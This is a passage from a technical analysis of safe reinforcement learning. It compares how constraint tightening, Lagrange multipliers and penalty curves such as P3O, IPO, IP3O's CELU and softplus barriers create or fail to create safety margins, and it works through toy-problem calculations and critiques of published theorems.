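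Some algorithms build the safety margin into the cost estimate. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* trains the critic to predict higher costs for the current policy's actions than for the cautious actions in its memory. During exploration, the agent also samples several actions and takes the one with the lowest predicted cost. This should make the agent more careful, but there is no direct way to tell how much estimation error the margin covers.

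### Distance in the world

A physical margin h(s) is a property of a state s, such as the distance to the nearest hazard in metres or the speed cap minus the current speed. The margin of an episode is the smallest value of h(s) among the states visited.

The usual benchmark costs do not measure how far an agent stays from a hazard, since a path one centimetre outside it has the same cost as a path one metre away. Distance affects expected cost only by changing the chance that the agent enters the hazard. A designer can penalize closeness by enlarging the hazard in the cost function, for instance by assigning a cost to every step within half a metre of the actual hazard.

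Control barrier functions regulate the distance directly. In a simple version, the controller may take only actions for which

h(next state) ≥ (1 − ρ) h(current state),

with ρ between 0 and 1. If ρ = 0.1, a robot 10 metres from a hazard may come at most 1 metre closer on the next step, then 0.9 metres, and so on. It can approach the hazard but must slow down as it does so.

This works only if a permitted action always exists, and for a fast vehicle it may not. A car moving at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If it is 10 metres from a wall, it will crash even though its current distance is positive. Reachability analysis therefore replaces the current distance with the smallest future distance under the best possible control. For this car the value is −15 metres, where the negative sign marks a shortfall in stopping distance. At 10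 metres per second from the same distance, the car needs 6.25 metres to stop, so the value is 3.75 metres. Both approaches need a model of how the system moves, which most agents in this field do not have.

In *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) note that a robot can meet a minimum speed on average while constantly speeding up and slowing down. They therefore applied the constraint to every state the policy visits, with a separate multiplier for each state. The constraint is still on the expected future return from each state, not on the distance from a limit. Some states cannot satisfy it, such as when a pendulum is still swinging up.

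### Two robots at a pond

Hazra and colleagues illustrate their method with a robot that has to reach a rock on the far side of a pond. The shortest path follows the water's edge, where the robot may fall in. If the incentive to avoid risk is too strong, the robot keeps well away from the water but never reaches the rock.

Two variations on this example separate the kinds of margin. One robot always walks along the edge and never slips. The other keeps 5 metres away, but once in a thousand runs a fault sends it into the water, at a cost of 500. With a limit of 25, they compare as follows:

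| Margin | Edge robot | Distant robot |
|---|---|---|
| Unused expected cost | 25 | 24.5 |
| Tail margin, worst 10% | 25 | 20 |
| Tail margin, worst 1% | 25 | −25 |
| Usual distance from the water | 0 m | 5 m |

The edge robot is better by every measure of cost, but its record depends on conditions staying the same. A gust of wind, or an adversary who shifts its position estimate by ten centimetres, could put it in the water. Neither would much affect the distant robot, but that robot has a rare fault that its usual distance from the water does not reveal. Even the tail margin reveals the fault only if α is small enough.

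A test of 100 runs would probably not distinguish the two robots by cost, since the distant robot has a 90 percent chance of completing all 100 without a fall. A 95 percent chance of seeing at least one fall requires about 3,000 runs. The formula for the statistical margin also fails here, because the measured standard deviation after 100 runs with no falls is zero, so the formula adds no allowance. An exact calculation gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 3 percent on the chance of a fall per run. If each fall costs 500, the expected cost could be as high as 15, so the test supports a margin of about 10 for either robot.

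### Training to a tightened limit

The simplest way to get a margin is to train with a limit of d − Δ instead of d. Any constrained method can do this without changes to its algorithm. In the toy problem, setting Δ = 5 lowers the reward by 11 units, slightly more than the 10 predicted from the shadow price, because the shadow price rises as the limit tightens.

In a real task nobody knows the reward curve, but the coin toss from the previous section gives an upper bound on the loss. Take the best permitted policy, with cost d, and any strictly safe policy, with cost c₀ below d. Following the safe policy in a fraction Δ/(d − c₀) of episodes lowers the expected cost to exactly d − Δ. The best policy under the tightened limit does at least as well as this mixture, so

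reward lost ≤ Δ/(d − c₀) × (best permitted reward − safe policy's reward).

In the toy problem, with the idle robot as the safe policy, the bound is 5/25 × 75 = 15. The bound grows quickly if the safest known policy uses most of the limit. If that policy had a cost of 20 and earned nothing, a Δ of 5 could eliminate the entire reward.

### How much tightening guarantees zero violation

Theoretical guarantees for learning algorithms usually ensure that the learned policy exceeds the limit by at most a small error. If the algorithm aims for a limit that is stricter by more than that error, its policy should meet the real one. Bai, Bedi and colleagues worked this out in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) for problems small enough to list every state and action. They tighten the limit by an amount Δ proportional to 1/√T,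 where T is the number of samples, so four times as much data halves Δ. Their guarantee requires that a strictly safe policy exists and that Δ is at most half of that policy's margin.

The experiment used a simulated queue with room for five customers and two constraints. With tightening, the average constraint values over 200 simulations stayed within their limits, and the reward was similar to the reward without tightening. The formula for Δ, the amount of tightening, contains a constant that the theory does not specify. In the experiment it was 0.02, which makes Δ about 0.0075, compared with an available margin of 0.2. The results therefore support tightening in general more than any particular amount.

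Their guarantee holds on average over training runs and only for the final policy, which is trained in a simulator. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) addresses the harder problem of staying within the limit while learning. One of its algorithms must be given a strictly safe policy in advance. The algorithm adds an allowance to each estimated cost, with a larger allowance for actions it has tried less often, and follows the known policy until the estimates are good enough to permit others. With high probability, the policy it uses in every episode has an expected cost within the limit. The actual cost of a single episode can still exceed the limit, because "zero violation" in this literature refers to expected cost.

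The other algorithm takes as input only the cost of a policy known to be strictly safe. In episode k, it tightens the limit by an amount that shrinks roughly as √(log k / k). Over K episodes, the total tightening grows about as fast as √K, which is enough to cancel the violations caused by estimation error. The total violation therefore stays below a constant however long training continues.

That constant can be enormous. For example, a problem might have ten states, four actions, ten steps per episode, a limit of 5 and a safe policy with zero cost. At 95 percent confidence, the tightening given by the formula takes about six billion episodes to fall to 2.5, half of the available margin. Early on, it exceeds the limit, so no policy can satisfy the tightened problem. Such worst-case formulas show how the tightening should shrink, but they are useless for choosing its size.

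The total also lets safe episodes offset unsafe ones. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) calls this total "soft violation" and distinguishes it from "hard violation", which counts only the amounts over the limit. An agent whose cost swings around the limit can therefore do well on the soft measure. For example, under a limit of 25, a policy that alternates between expected costs of 15 and 35 has no soft violation, but its hard violation grows by 10 every second episode.

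Requiring zero violation also takes more data. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) proves that learning under a constraint takes about as much data as learning without one if small violations are acceptable, and that no algorithm can avoid needing more if they are not. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) reaches the same conclusion for agents that learn by acting rather than by querying a simulator. For episodes of H steps with costs of at most 1 per step, its bound for zero violation is (H/ζ)² times its bound for small violations.

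This factor seems to come from the bound on lost reward. To lose no more than ε of reward, the algorithm can tighten the limit by only about εζ/H. It must then estimate the cost to that precision, and the data needed grows with the inverse square of the allowed error. With 1,000 steps and a limit of 25, ζ is at most 25, so the factor is at least 1,600, ignoring constants and logarithms.

All of these results assume that ζ is above zero. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same assumption and says that a strictly safe policy is often available in practice. That seems right for a robot that can stand still, but less so for a car in traffic or an aircraft in flight.

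### Whether a margin is only a stricter limit

An incentive to stay inside the limit often has the same effect on the policy at the end of training as simply tightening the limit. Suppose the agent maximises J_R − F(J_C), where F is any penalty that never falls as cost rises, and suppose the best policy has a cost of c*. No policy with a cost of c* or less can earn more reward, because it would then have a higher objective. A limit of c* would therefore have produced the same policy. In the toy problem, any incentive that leaves the agent at a cost of 20 gives it a reward of 64, as a limit of 20 would.

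But the path to that policy can differ. Under the ordinary multiplier update with K_I = 0.01, tightening the limit from 25 to 20 lowers the first peak in cost only from 37.1 to 34.5. The multiplier still does nothing until the cost reaches 20, when the cost is rising faster than it would be at 25. The second peak falls from 25.8 to 21.0, which is within the real limit of 25. Tightening therefore controls the later swings but barely reduces the first overshoot. Keeping the first peak below 25 would require training with a limit of about 1.7 and giving up 91 percent of the reward. A penalty curve that already slopes upward below the limit can slow the agent before it reaches the limit.

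A stricter limit on total cost also doesn't determine which hazards the agent avoids. An agent that must cut its expected cost from 25 to 20 loses the least reward by giving up the risks that earn the least, and these may not be the most dangerous ones. If shortcuts along a cliff and through a puddle both cost 1 per step, but the cliff shortcut saves more time, the agent gives up the puddle shortcut first. An incentive based only on the total has the same problem. To guard against particular hazards, the designer needs separate limits for them, a physical margin, or a cost function that assigns a higher cost to the cliff.

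A stricter limit on average cost can partly replace a tail margin. CVaR at α = 0.1 is the mean cost of the worst tenth of episodes, so when costs cannot be negative, it is at most ten times the overall mean. In Yang and colleagues' navigation task, an average limit of 1.5 would therefore have guaranteed that a policy met the tail limit of 15, and WCSAC at α = 0.1 finished with a mean of 1.4. But the average limit would also have ruled out some policies that meet the tail limit, such as one with a cost of exactly 15 in every episode.

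## How a penalty curve can reward staying inside

To slow the agent down before it reaches the limit, a designer can subtract a fixed curve F from the training objective, which becomes

J_R(π) − F(x), where x = J_C(π) − d.

When x is negative, the policy is inside the limit by a margin of m = −x. Four published algorithms use four curves that differ mainly in how strongly they discourage cost while the policy still meets the limit.

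### The slope is a price

If the policy's expected cost rises slightly, the penalty rises by the slope F′(x) times the increase. The slope is therefore a price per unit of cost. Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, it depends only on the current cost and not on past violations. The agent again settles where the price equals the slope of the reward, which in the toy problem is 2 + 0.08m at a margin of m:

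F′(−m) = 2 + 0.08m.

This condition does not depend on the curve's height. A curve that falls from 10 at the limit towards 0 deep inside looks like a penalty. Subtracting 10 everywhere makes it look like a reward for staying inside, but the best policy is the same. Hazra and colleagues describe IP3O's curve as an incentive inside the limit and a penalty outside it, because the curve crosses zero at the limit. Shifting the curve vertically so that it crosses zero at a margin of 1 would make no difference to training.

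The one exception is when the designer gives a bonus on every step and episodes can end early. The constant then matters because the agent collects more bonuses in a longer episode. In the MetaDrive driving simulator, where Hazra and colleagues tested a multi-agent version of IP3O, a crash ends the episode for that car. A bonus of 1 per step would give the car another reason not to crash, while a penalty of 1 per step would give it a reason to crash early. IP3O avoids this problem because it adds its curve once to the loss for the whole batch.

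### Four curves

*Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) introduced P3O, which has the simplest curve, F(x) = η max(0, x), where η is the penalty factor and max(0, x) is the ReLU function. The penalty is boundary-only because its slope is zero while the policy meets the limit and η once the policy exceeds it. The squared version, max(0, x)², is also boundary-only, and its slope is still zero at the limit itself. An agent trained with it therefore always settles slightly over a binding limit, by 0.96 in the toy problem.

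*IPO* (Liu, Ding and Liu, 2019) uses the logarithmic barrier, F(x) = −(1/t) log(−x), where t is a positive constant. At a margin of m = −x, the slope of the penalty is 1/(tm). With a weight 1/t of 10, the slope is 1 at a margin of 10, 2 at a margin of 5 and 10 at a margin of 1. It grows without bound as the margin shrinks. The barrier is undefined once the cost exceeds the limit, so the method needs a starting policy that already meets the limit. With a larger t, the barrier has almost no effect until the agent is very close to the limit. *CSPO* (2026) notes the drawback that gradients near the boundary become steeper.

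Kervadec, Dolz and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Deep Networks*, removed the need for a permitted starting point. They were training networks to outline objects in medical images, and they replaced the steepest part of the barrier with a straight line:

F(x) = −(1/τ) log(−x) if x ≤ −1/τ²

F(x) = τx − (1/τ) log(1/τ²) + 1/τ otherwise.

The two pieces meet at a margin of 1/τ², where they have the same height and the same slope, τ. The slope therefore rises as the agent approaches the limit, reaches τ just inside it, and stays at τ however large the violation becomes. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) brought this curve to constrained reinforcement learning. Its algorithm also gives the agent a bonus for exploring near the limit.

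IP3O's curve is η times the continuously differentiable exponential linear unit, or CELU:

CELU(x) = x if x ≥ 0

CELU(x) = a(exp(x/a) − 1) if x < 0.

The CELU scale a, which the paper writes as α, sets how far inside the limit the incentive extends. The incentive falls to 37 percent of its value at the limit when the margin equals a, and to 5 percent when the margin is three times a.

| Algorithm | Price at a margin of m | Price above the limit |
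|---|---|---|
| P3O | 0 | η |
| IPO | 1/(tm) | undefined |
| Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization | 1/(τm), but at most τ | τ |
| IP3O | η exp(−m/a) | η |

### Which methods wait for a violation

Hazra and colleagues write that both IPO and P3O activate their penalties only after a breach. This is true of P3O, but IPO's penalty grows as the margin shrinks, however large the margin is. The original IPO paper may have contributed to the confusion by introducing the barrier as an approximation to an ideal penalty that is zero inside the limit and infinite outside it. Unlike the ideal penalty, the barrier takes effect before a breach.

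Experiments with IPO show that its penalty curve can reward staying inside the limit. In one, a robot collected apples and was allowed to pick up at most one bomb per episode on average. An untrained policy picked up about 0.8. The average rose to about 1 under Constrained Policy Optimization, the trust-region method from 2017, and fell to about 0.25 under IPO. Both methods earned almost as much reward as their unconstrained versions, so the shadow price was close to zero and even a weak incentive was enough to maintain a large margin.

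OmniSafe's implementation of IPO also penalizes cost before it reaches the limit. It sets the penalty coefficient to a constant divided by the remaining margin, or to a fixed maximum if the result is too high or the cost is over the limit.

The Lagrangian term λ(J_C − d) is a straight line with slope λ on both sides of the limit. If λ is 2, the next unit of cost adds 2 to the penalty whether the agent's cost is 20 or 30. The other common mistake is to treat this line as flat below the limit. Yang and colleagues state that under the Lagrangian method "there is no penalty or change in gradient" as a policy approaches the limit, but the curve they use to illustrate this, which is flat until the limit and then rises, is P3O's. Kervadec and colleagues object to the slope below the limit, because a multiplier that stays positive keeps pushing the network to reduce a quantity that already meets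 its constraint.

Yang and colleagues are right that the multiplier does not rise as the agent approaches the limit from below. The incentive to keep a margin also doesn't last, because the usual update lowers the multiplier while the agent stays below the limit.

Boundary-only penalties have a further weakness when there are several constraints. Kervadec and colleagues note that a constraint the network already meets contributes no gradient, so a step that fixes a violated constraint can break the one that was met, and training can alternate between the two. In one of their tests, a network had to outline the darker of two circles using only constraints on the circle's size and centre. On a scale where 1 is a perfect outline, the extended barrier scored 0.945, a ReLU penalty with a growing multiplier scored 0.798, and an ordinary Lagrangian method scored 0.005. The test was in image segmentation,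 but the argument about gradients applies equally to a robot with separate limits on speed and collisions.

### IP3O's loss and update

IP3O follows the same routine as PPO, but its gradient steps reduce the loss

L = L_R + η Σ CELU(L_C),

where the sum has one term per constraint. L_R is the negative of PPO's objective, so reducing it raises the reward. The other part is

L_C = E[r × A_C]/(1 − γ) + J_C(π_k) − d.

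J_C(π_k) is the cost of the old policy π_k, computed from the batch of experience. The term with the cost advantage A_C predicts how much the new policy will change that cost, so L_C estimates x for the new policy. As in PPO, r is the clipped probability ratio.

By the chain rule, the gradient of the penalty is the gradient of L_C multiplied by the penalty's slope, η exp(−m/a). Each step is therefore the same as a step of a Lagrangian method with that slope as its multiplier. With η = 4 and a = 10, the multiplier is 0.54 at a margin of 20, 1.5 at 10, 2.4 at 5 and 4 at the limit. It changes as soon as the estimated cost does.

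Hazra and colleagues first considered a leaky ReLU, which keeps a constant fraction of the slope inside the limit and so acts there like the fixed penalty that constrained reinforcement learning was supposed to replace. They rejected it because the incentive to move further inside never fades, so the agent may become too cautious to reach its goal. The toy problem supports this concern. With η = 4, an inside slope of 40 percent gives a penalty of 1.6 per unit of cost, which is below the shadow price of 2, so the agent goes straight to the limit. At 60 percent the margin is 5, and at 90 percent it is 20 and the reward drops to 19. If every unit of cost added the same reward, the agent would either use the whole limit or incur no cost at all.

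The ordinary exponential linear unit, a(exp(x) − 1), gradually flattens inside the limit, but its slope jumps from a to 1 at the limit unless a is 1. IP3O uses CELU because it divides x by a inside the exponential, which removes the jump.

### Where the agent settles

These are the toy problem's solutions for several settings, without noise or estimation error:

| Curve | Expected cost | Margin | Reward |
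|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, η = 4 | 25 | 0 | 75 |
| Log barrier, weight 10 | 20.7 | 4.3 | 65.7 |
| Extended barrier, τ = 4 | 24.9 | 0.12 | 74.8 |
| Extended barrier, τ = 1 | 37.5 | −12.5 | 93.75 |
| CELU, η = 4, a = 10 | 19.9 | 5.1 | 63.8 |
| CELU, η = 4, a = 0.5 | 24.7 | 0.34 | 74.3 |

The ReLU penalty has a slope of 0 just inside the limit and 4 just outside it. The reward slope of 2 lies between these, so the agent stops exactly at the limit. It stops at the same point for any η above 2.

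For the log barrier, the condition is 10/m = 2 + 0.08m, which rearranges to 0.08m² + 2m − 10 = 0 and gives m = 4.27. For CELU it is 4 exp(−m/10) = 2 + 0.08m. This has no simple solution, but m = 5.08 makes both sides about 2.41.

If the shadow price stayed at λ* for every margin, the formulas would be simpler:

- log barrier: m = 1/(tλ*)
- CELU: m = a ln(η/λ*), if η ≥ λ*
- extended barrier: m = 1/(τλ*), if τ ≥ λ*.

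In CELU's formula, doubling the scale a doubles the margin, while doubling η adds only 0.69a. With a = 0.5 and η at twice the shadow price, the margin is 0.35 cost units, or about a third of one unsafe step per episode.

All three margins shrink as the shadow price rises, so the agent keeps the smallest margin where breaking the limit would increase reward the most. The log barrier with a weight of 10 gives a margin of 5 at a shadow price of 2, and 1.25 at a shadow price of 8. CELU with η = 4 and a = 10 gives a margin of 6.9 at a shadow price of 2, no margin at 4, and a permanent violation at 8. The log barrier leaves some margin at any shadow price because its marginal penalty is unbounded, whereas the marginal penalty under IP3O never exceeds η.

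The extended barrier limits the size of the margin because τ sets both the penalty's maximum slope, τ, and the logarithm's weight, 1/τ. A larger margin needs a smaller τ, but if τ falls below the shadow price λ*, the agent settles outside the limit. The largest possible margin is therefore about 1/λ*². In the toy problem, it is 0.245, at τ = 2.02. The log barrier that gave a margin of 4.3 corresponds to τ = 0.1. Extending that barrier caps its slope at 0.1, and the agent settles at a cost of 48.75, almost as if there were no limit.

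Setting the constant and the maximum penalty coefficient separately would solve this, and OmniSafe's version of IPO already lets the user do so. With a constant of 10 and a maximum of 4, the toy problem's margin would be 4.3, and an agent that started outside the limit would still have a reason to return.

### The effect of units on the margin

These formulas apply in whatever units the loss uses, and published versions of the loss use different units. The average advantage of a new policy's actions equals the resulting change in expected return times 1 − γ, which is 0.01 for γ = 0.99. An algorithm may apply this factor to the reward, the cost, or both.

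As printed in the paper, IP3O's loss applies the factor to the reward term but not to the cost term, so a shadow price of 2 appears in the loss as 0.02. Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization scales its objective in the same way. This raises its largest possible margin from 0.25 to 2,500 cost units, far more than any limit in these benchmarks, so the cap on the margin is harmless.

The P3O paper applies the factor to the cost as well. The shadow price stays at 2, but an excess of one cost unit appears as 0.01, so a CELU curve in those units would reach 100 times further inside the limit. OmniSafe's code for P3O instead adds the unscaled difference between the episode cost and the limit to the average cost advantage, so the shadow price is still 2 but the curve keeps its original width.

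Hazra and colleagues set η to 20 and used a = 0.1 for navigation, 0.5 for the velocity tasks and 1 for Bullet Safety Gym. For a constant shadow price of 2, these settings would give the following margins, in cost units:

| Scaling | a = 0.1 | a = 0.5 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP3O's printed loss | 0.69 | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| OmniSafe's P3O code | 0.23 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| P3O's printed loss | 23 | 115 | 230 |

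The last row can't be right for a limit of 25, since a margin can't exceed the limit when costs are never negative. It also conflicts with the frequent violations that Hazra and colleagues report at a = 0.1. Their baselines come from OmniSafe, so the middle row is a reasonable guess for IP3O too. In both of the first two rows, the designed margin is a small part of the limit. Shadow prices differ between tasks, but because of the logarithm, even a price 100 times lower would add only 4.6a to the margin.

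P3O also rescales the estimated advantages to a standard spread, so that one penalty factor works across tasks. This rescaling changes the shadow price in the loss again, so a designer cannot calculate the margin from η and a alone.

### The theorem that would remove the margin

Zhang and colleagues prove that P3O's penalty is exact, meaning that the penalised problem has the same solutions as the constrained one, provided that η is at least as large as the shadow price. The proof compares any policy with the best permitted one. Replacing η by λ* can only lower the penalty, and replacing max(0, x) by x can only lower it further, so

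−J_R + η max(0, x) ≥ −J_R + λ*x.

The right-hand side is the negative of the Lagrangian, and the best permitted policy minimises it. Both penalty terms are zero for that policy, so no other policy can have a lower loss under P3O.

Hazra and colleagues' Theorem 1 makes the same claim for IP3O: if η ≥ λ*, the policy that training converges to also solves the original constrained problem. Their proof follows the same route and needs

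η CELU(x) ≥ λ*x

for every x. Above the limit this holds. Below the limit they justify it by observing that CELU(x) is never less than −a, which is true but not enough.

With η = 4, λ* = 2, a = 10 and x = −5, the left-hand side is 4 × 10 × (exp(−0.5) − 1) ≈ −15.7 and the right-hand side is −10. The left-hand side is smaller, so the inequality fails. With the same η, λ* and a, it fails at every margin between 0 and 15.9.

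The theorem's conclusion also fails. The toy problem is a valid one-step constrained Markov decision process in which the agent chooses a cost c between 0 and 50. The best permitted policy has a reward of 75 and a penalty of zero, for a total of 75. The policy with a cost of 19.9 has a reward of 63.8, and the CELU term adds 15.9, for a total of 79.7. IP3O's objective is therefore higher for the policy with the margin, even though η is twice the shadow price.

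If η is exactly λ*, the inequality does hold, because exp(u) is never less than 1 + u. The original optimum then remains optimal, and there is no safety margin. The marginal penalty equals the shadow price at the limit and is lower everywhere inside it, so the agent has no reason to stop short of the limit.

The error in the theorem does not undermine the algorithm, because a designer who wants a margin has to give up exactness anyway. If the theorem were true, IP3O would end at the limit on every task where the limit binds, and its incentive would have no lasting effect. The ReLU can be exact for a range of η because its kink covers every slope from 0 to η. A smooth curve has only one slope at the limit, so it can preserve the original optimum only if that slope equals the shadow price.

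### How much reward the margin can cost

Since the agent does give up reward for its margin, the useful guarantee is a bound on the loss. One argument covers all the curves. Suppose the agent settles at a margin m where the price is p, and suppose its policy maximises the Lagrangian for that price. The Lagrangian is then at least as high as for the best permitted policy, which gives

reward lost ≤ p × m.

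For the log barrier, p × m = (1/(tm)) × m = 1/t for any margin m. Liu and colleagues prove this duality gap for IPO, with one 1/t term for each constraint. In the toy problem, the bound is 10 and the actual loss is 9.3.

Kervadec and colleagues extend the result to their barrier by checking three cases. On the logarithmic part, p × m is 1/τ as before. On the straight part inside the limit, the penalty's slope p is τ and the margin m is at most 1/τ², so the product is at most 1/τ. Outside the limit, the margin is negative and so is the product. Yang and colleagues' bound for Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization is 1/τ per constraint plus the largest possible exploration bonus.

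A small gap does not show that a policy is safe. With τ = 1, the toy agent settles at a cost of 37.5 and earns a reward of 93.75. It easily satisfies the bound because it has lost no reward. Kervadec and colleagues say that the guarantee applies to solutions that meet the constraints, and that it does not strictly hold for neural networks, because their training can stop at a policy that is only locally optimal.

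For CELU, p × m is ηm exp(−m/a), which is at most 0.37ηa. With η = 4 and a = 10, the reward lost is at most 14.7, and the actual loss is 11.2.

Hazra and colleagues' own bound, Theorem 2, is much looser. It bounds the error in the loss when IP3O optimises its approximate objective. One of the two sources of this error is the use of data from the old policy to evaluate the new one, which adds terms that grow with the square root of the KL divergence between the two policies. In a similar bound for P3O, the error grows in proportion to η, which is why Zhang and colleagues advise against simply choosing an enormous penalty factor.

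The other source is the margin. CELU's slope never reaches zero, so Hazra and colleagues suggest switching the incentive off once the curve has fallen to −a(1 − h), for some small h. This happens at a margin of |a ln h|, and they add η times this margin to the error bound for each constraint. With η = 4, a = 10 and h = 0.01, the term is 184, more than the toy problem's entire reward. They report that they didn't need the cutoff in practice, but without it h is effectively zero and the bound is infinite.

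### Why a fixed curve swings less

The ordinary Lagrange multiplier overshoots because it keeps rising until the cost is back at the limit. A fixed curve has no such memory. In the toy problem's continuous-time version, the cost moves at a speed of

dc/dt = R′(c) − F′(x),

which depends only on the cost itself. The agent cannot pass through its resting point, because its speed there is zero. With the CELU curve from the table, a cost that starts below 19.9 rises to 19.9 and stops. Under the ordinary multiplier with K_I = 0.01, it first reached 37.1.

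P3O's cost would also stop at exactly 25 without overshooting, so the fixed penalty curve, not the margin, prevents slow swings. The disadvantage is that a fixed curve, unlike a Lagrange multiplier, does not adjust toward the shadow price, so the user has to guess a high enough η or τ.

Yang and colleagues make a stronger claim in their Proposition 2, that the total violation under Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization is lower than under Lagrangian methods by an amount that grows without limit as training continues. The toy problem contradicts this if only costs above the limit count as violations. The ordinary multiplier's swings die out after a total excess of 268, so no method can improve on it by more than 268. With τ = 1, the barrier eventually does much worse, because the agent stays 12.5 over the limit forever.

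The shape of the curve does matter in real training, which moves in finite steps. Suppose each update moves the toy problem's cost by the speed above multiplied by a step length of 1. Under a ReLU with η = 20, the value Hazra and colleagues used for IP3O, a policy just inside the limit moves to about 2 above it. The full penalty then applies, and the next update moves the policy to 16 below the limit. It takes seven updates to climb back over the limit, and the cycle repeats. Control engineers call such rapid switching "chatter".

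OmniSafe's code makes this kind of switching likely. Within a batch, only the average cost advantage changes with the policy, and a change of one cost unit shifts that average by roughly 0.01. P3O's penalty therefore stays on or off for the whole batch unless the measured cost is very close to the limit.

A smooth curve avoids chatter because its slope changes gradually, but only if the updates are small compared with the width of the curve. For CELU, the step length near the resting point must be less than about 2a/λ*. With a = 10 and η = 4, the exact limit in the toy problem is 6.2, and a step length of 1 removes about a third of the remaining error at each update. With a = 0.5, the limit is 0.48, so a step length of 1 causes chatter even though the curve is smooth. For the log barriers, the margin replaces a in this limit, so a barrier that holds a small margin behaves in practice much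 like a curve with a kink.

Noise creates the same problem of scale. In the earlier example, the average cost of a twenty-episode batch had a standard error of about 9. The slope of a CELU curve with a = 0.5 rises from almost zero to its full value, η, over about 2 cost units, so in most batches the slope is near either zero or η.

A boundary-only penalty such as the ReLU has no slope inside the limit, but noise in the cost estimate gives it one on average. A policy with a true margin of 9.8 will appear to exceed the limit in about 14 percent of such batches. If η is 20, the average slope is then about 2.8, which is just enough to hold the toy agent at that margin, as long as each update is small and the batches have independent errors. Replacing the ReLU with CELU at a = 0.5 increases the margin only to 10.2.

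Zhang and colleagues found that P3O's cost converged close to the limit, so their noise was probably smaller or their penalty factor closer to the shadow price. But if IP3O ends a benchmark with a margin of several units, its penalty curve may not be the cause. Training with a ReLU penalty and the same η, batch size and cost scaling would show how much of the margin remains without that curve.

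## What adapts during training, and what can go wrong

With a fixed penalty curve, the designer has to guess how steep it should be and how far inside the limit it should reach. Several newer methods instead adjust something during training. Their designers usually call them adaptive, but the methods differ greatly in which signal they measure, which quantity they change in response, and how fast they change it.

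The ordinary Lagrange multiplier and IP3O both adjust the penalty on cost using the cost measured in each batch. The multiplier adjusts it gradually over many batches, while IP3O does so immediately, although its penalty factor η and CELU scale a stay fixed throughout training.

### A penalty parameter that can fall again

Dey, Dasgupta and Dey (2024), in *P2BPO*, combine a smooth curve with a penalty parameter that changes during training. They illustrate the curve with a robot that crosses a grid to collect a diamond, at a cost of 1 for each red square it enters and with a limit of 2. A boundary-only penalty treats paths through zero, one or two red squares alike. Their barrier is "permeable": a little of the penalty leaks through to the permitted side, so the path with a cost of 2 is slightly penalised too. The curve is the softplus function,

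F(x) = (1/β) ln(1 + exp(βx)),

where x is again J_C − d. Its slope is one half at the limit, approaches 1 far outside and fades to zero deep inside. A larger β gives a sharper bend, and for very large β the curve is practically a ReLU.

The penalty parameter, χ, follows the same update rule as the ordinary Lagrange multiplier. The printed loss leaves χ out, but the algorithm updates it for every training batch, so it presumably multiplies the curve. Dey and colleagues describe χ as starting low and rising as the agent violates the constraint, but under this rule it can also fall, and a positive χ stops changing only when the cost equals the limit. In the toy problem, that happens at a cost of 25 and χ = 4, since the slope there is one half and the shadow price is 2. A fixed χ above 4 would have kept the cost below the limit, but the update lowers χ until the margin is gone. This fits the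 results on two circle tasks, where the limit was 25 and the trained policies had average costs of 25.

The curve still helps by damping the swings. If the loss uses P3O's units and γ = 0.99, the toy problem near the limit becomes

y″ + (0.08 + 0.01β)y′ + 0.5K·y = 0,

where K is the step size for χ. With K = 0.01, the swings disappear once the friction exceeds 0.14. Dey and colleagues tried several values of β on a running task with a humanoid robot, and the pattern matches:

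| β | Friction in the toy problem | Cost of the humanoid robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | wave-like, with low reward |
| 10 | 0.18 | balanced, with higher reward |
| 100 | 1.08 | fluctuates close to the limit |

With β = 1, the bend is so wide that the slope stays near one half for many cost units on either side of the limit, and the method is almost an ordinary Lagrangian. With β = 100, the slope goes from 12 to 88 percent of its full value within four cost units. That range is smaller than the noise in a typical batch, so the penalty switches on and off. Dey and colleagues suggest choosing β by binary search and leave adapting it during training to future work.

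*Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2024) uses a neural network to set the penalty because a suitable one is difficult to choose by hand. In optimisation theory, an exterior penalty applies only when a constraint is violated. Learning the penalty may therefore bring the cost back within the limit faster after a violation, but it does not create a safety margin.

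### A bonus for acting near the limit

Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization keeps the shape of its barrier fixed and adapts exploration instead. For each constraint, its objective includes a bonus I, multiplied by a weight w. In the published version,

I = σ(α₁d − α₂|x|) × Softmax( k|A_C| / ((1 − γ) max(|x|, ε)) ).

The first factor is a gate, which the logistic function σ keeps between 0 (closed) and 1 (open). It opens as the policy's cost approaches the limit. With d = 25, α₁ = 0.2 and α₂ = 1, the gate is 99 percent open at the limit, half open at a distance of 5 and less than 1 percent open at a distance of 10. Because the formula uses the absolute value of x, the gate is the same for a policy 5 units over the limit as for one 5 units under it.

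The second factor divides the bonus among actions. It scores each action by |A_C|, the size of its cost advantage, which measures how much the action changes the expected cost. Dividing by |x| increases the scores near the limit, and the small constant ε prevents division by zero. The softmax converts the scores into positive shares that add up to 1, presumably across the actions in a batch, and k controls how unequal the shares are. The weight w scales the bonus to a chosen fraction, ω, of the objective's largest value.

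The shares can be extremely unequal. Suppose k = 1, γ = 0.99 and the policy is 5 units inside the limit. Two actions with cost advantages of 3 and 2.9 then have scores of 60 and 58, and the first action's share is about seven times the second's. At 1 unit inside the limit, the scores are 300 and 290, and the first share is about 22,000 times the second.

The formula rewards actions that have a large effect on cost, whether they raise or lower it. If braking hard has a cost advantage of −3 and accelerating past the speed cap has one of +3, both get the same bonus, while holding a steady speed gets almost none. Yang and colleagues nevertheless write that the bonus encourages staying within the limit "without rewarding unsafe deviations".

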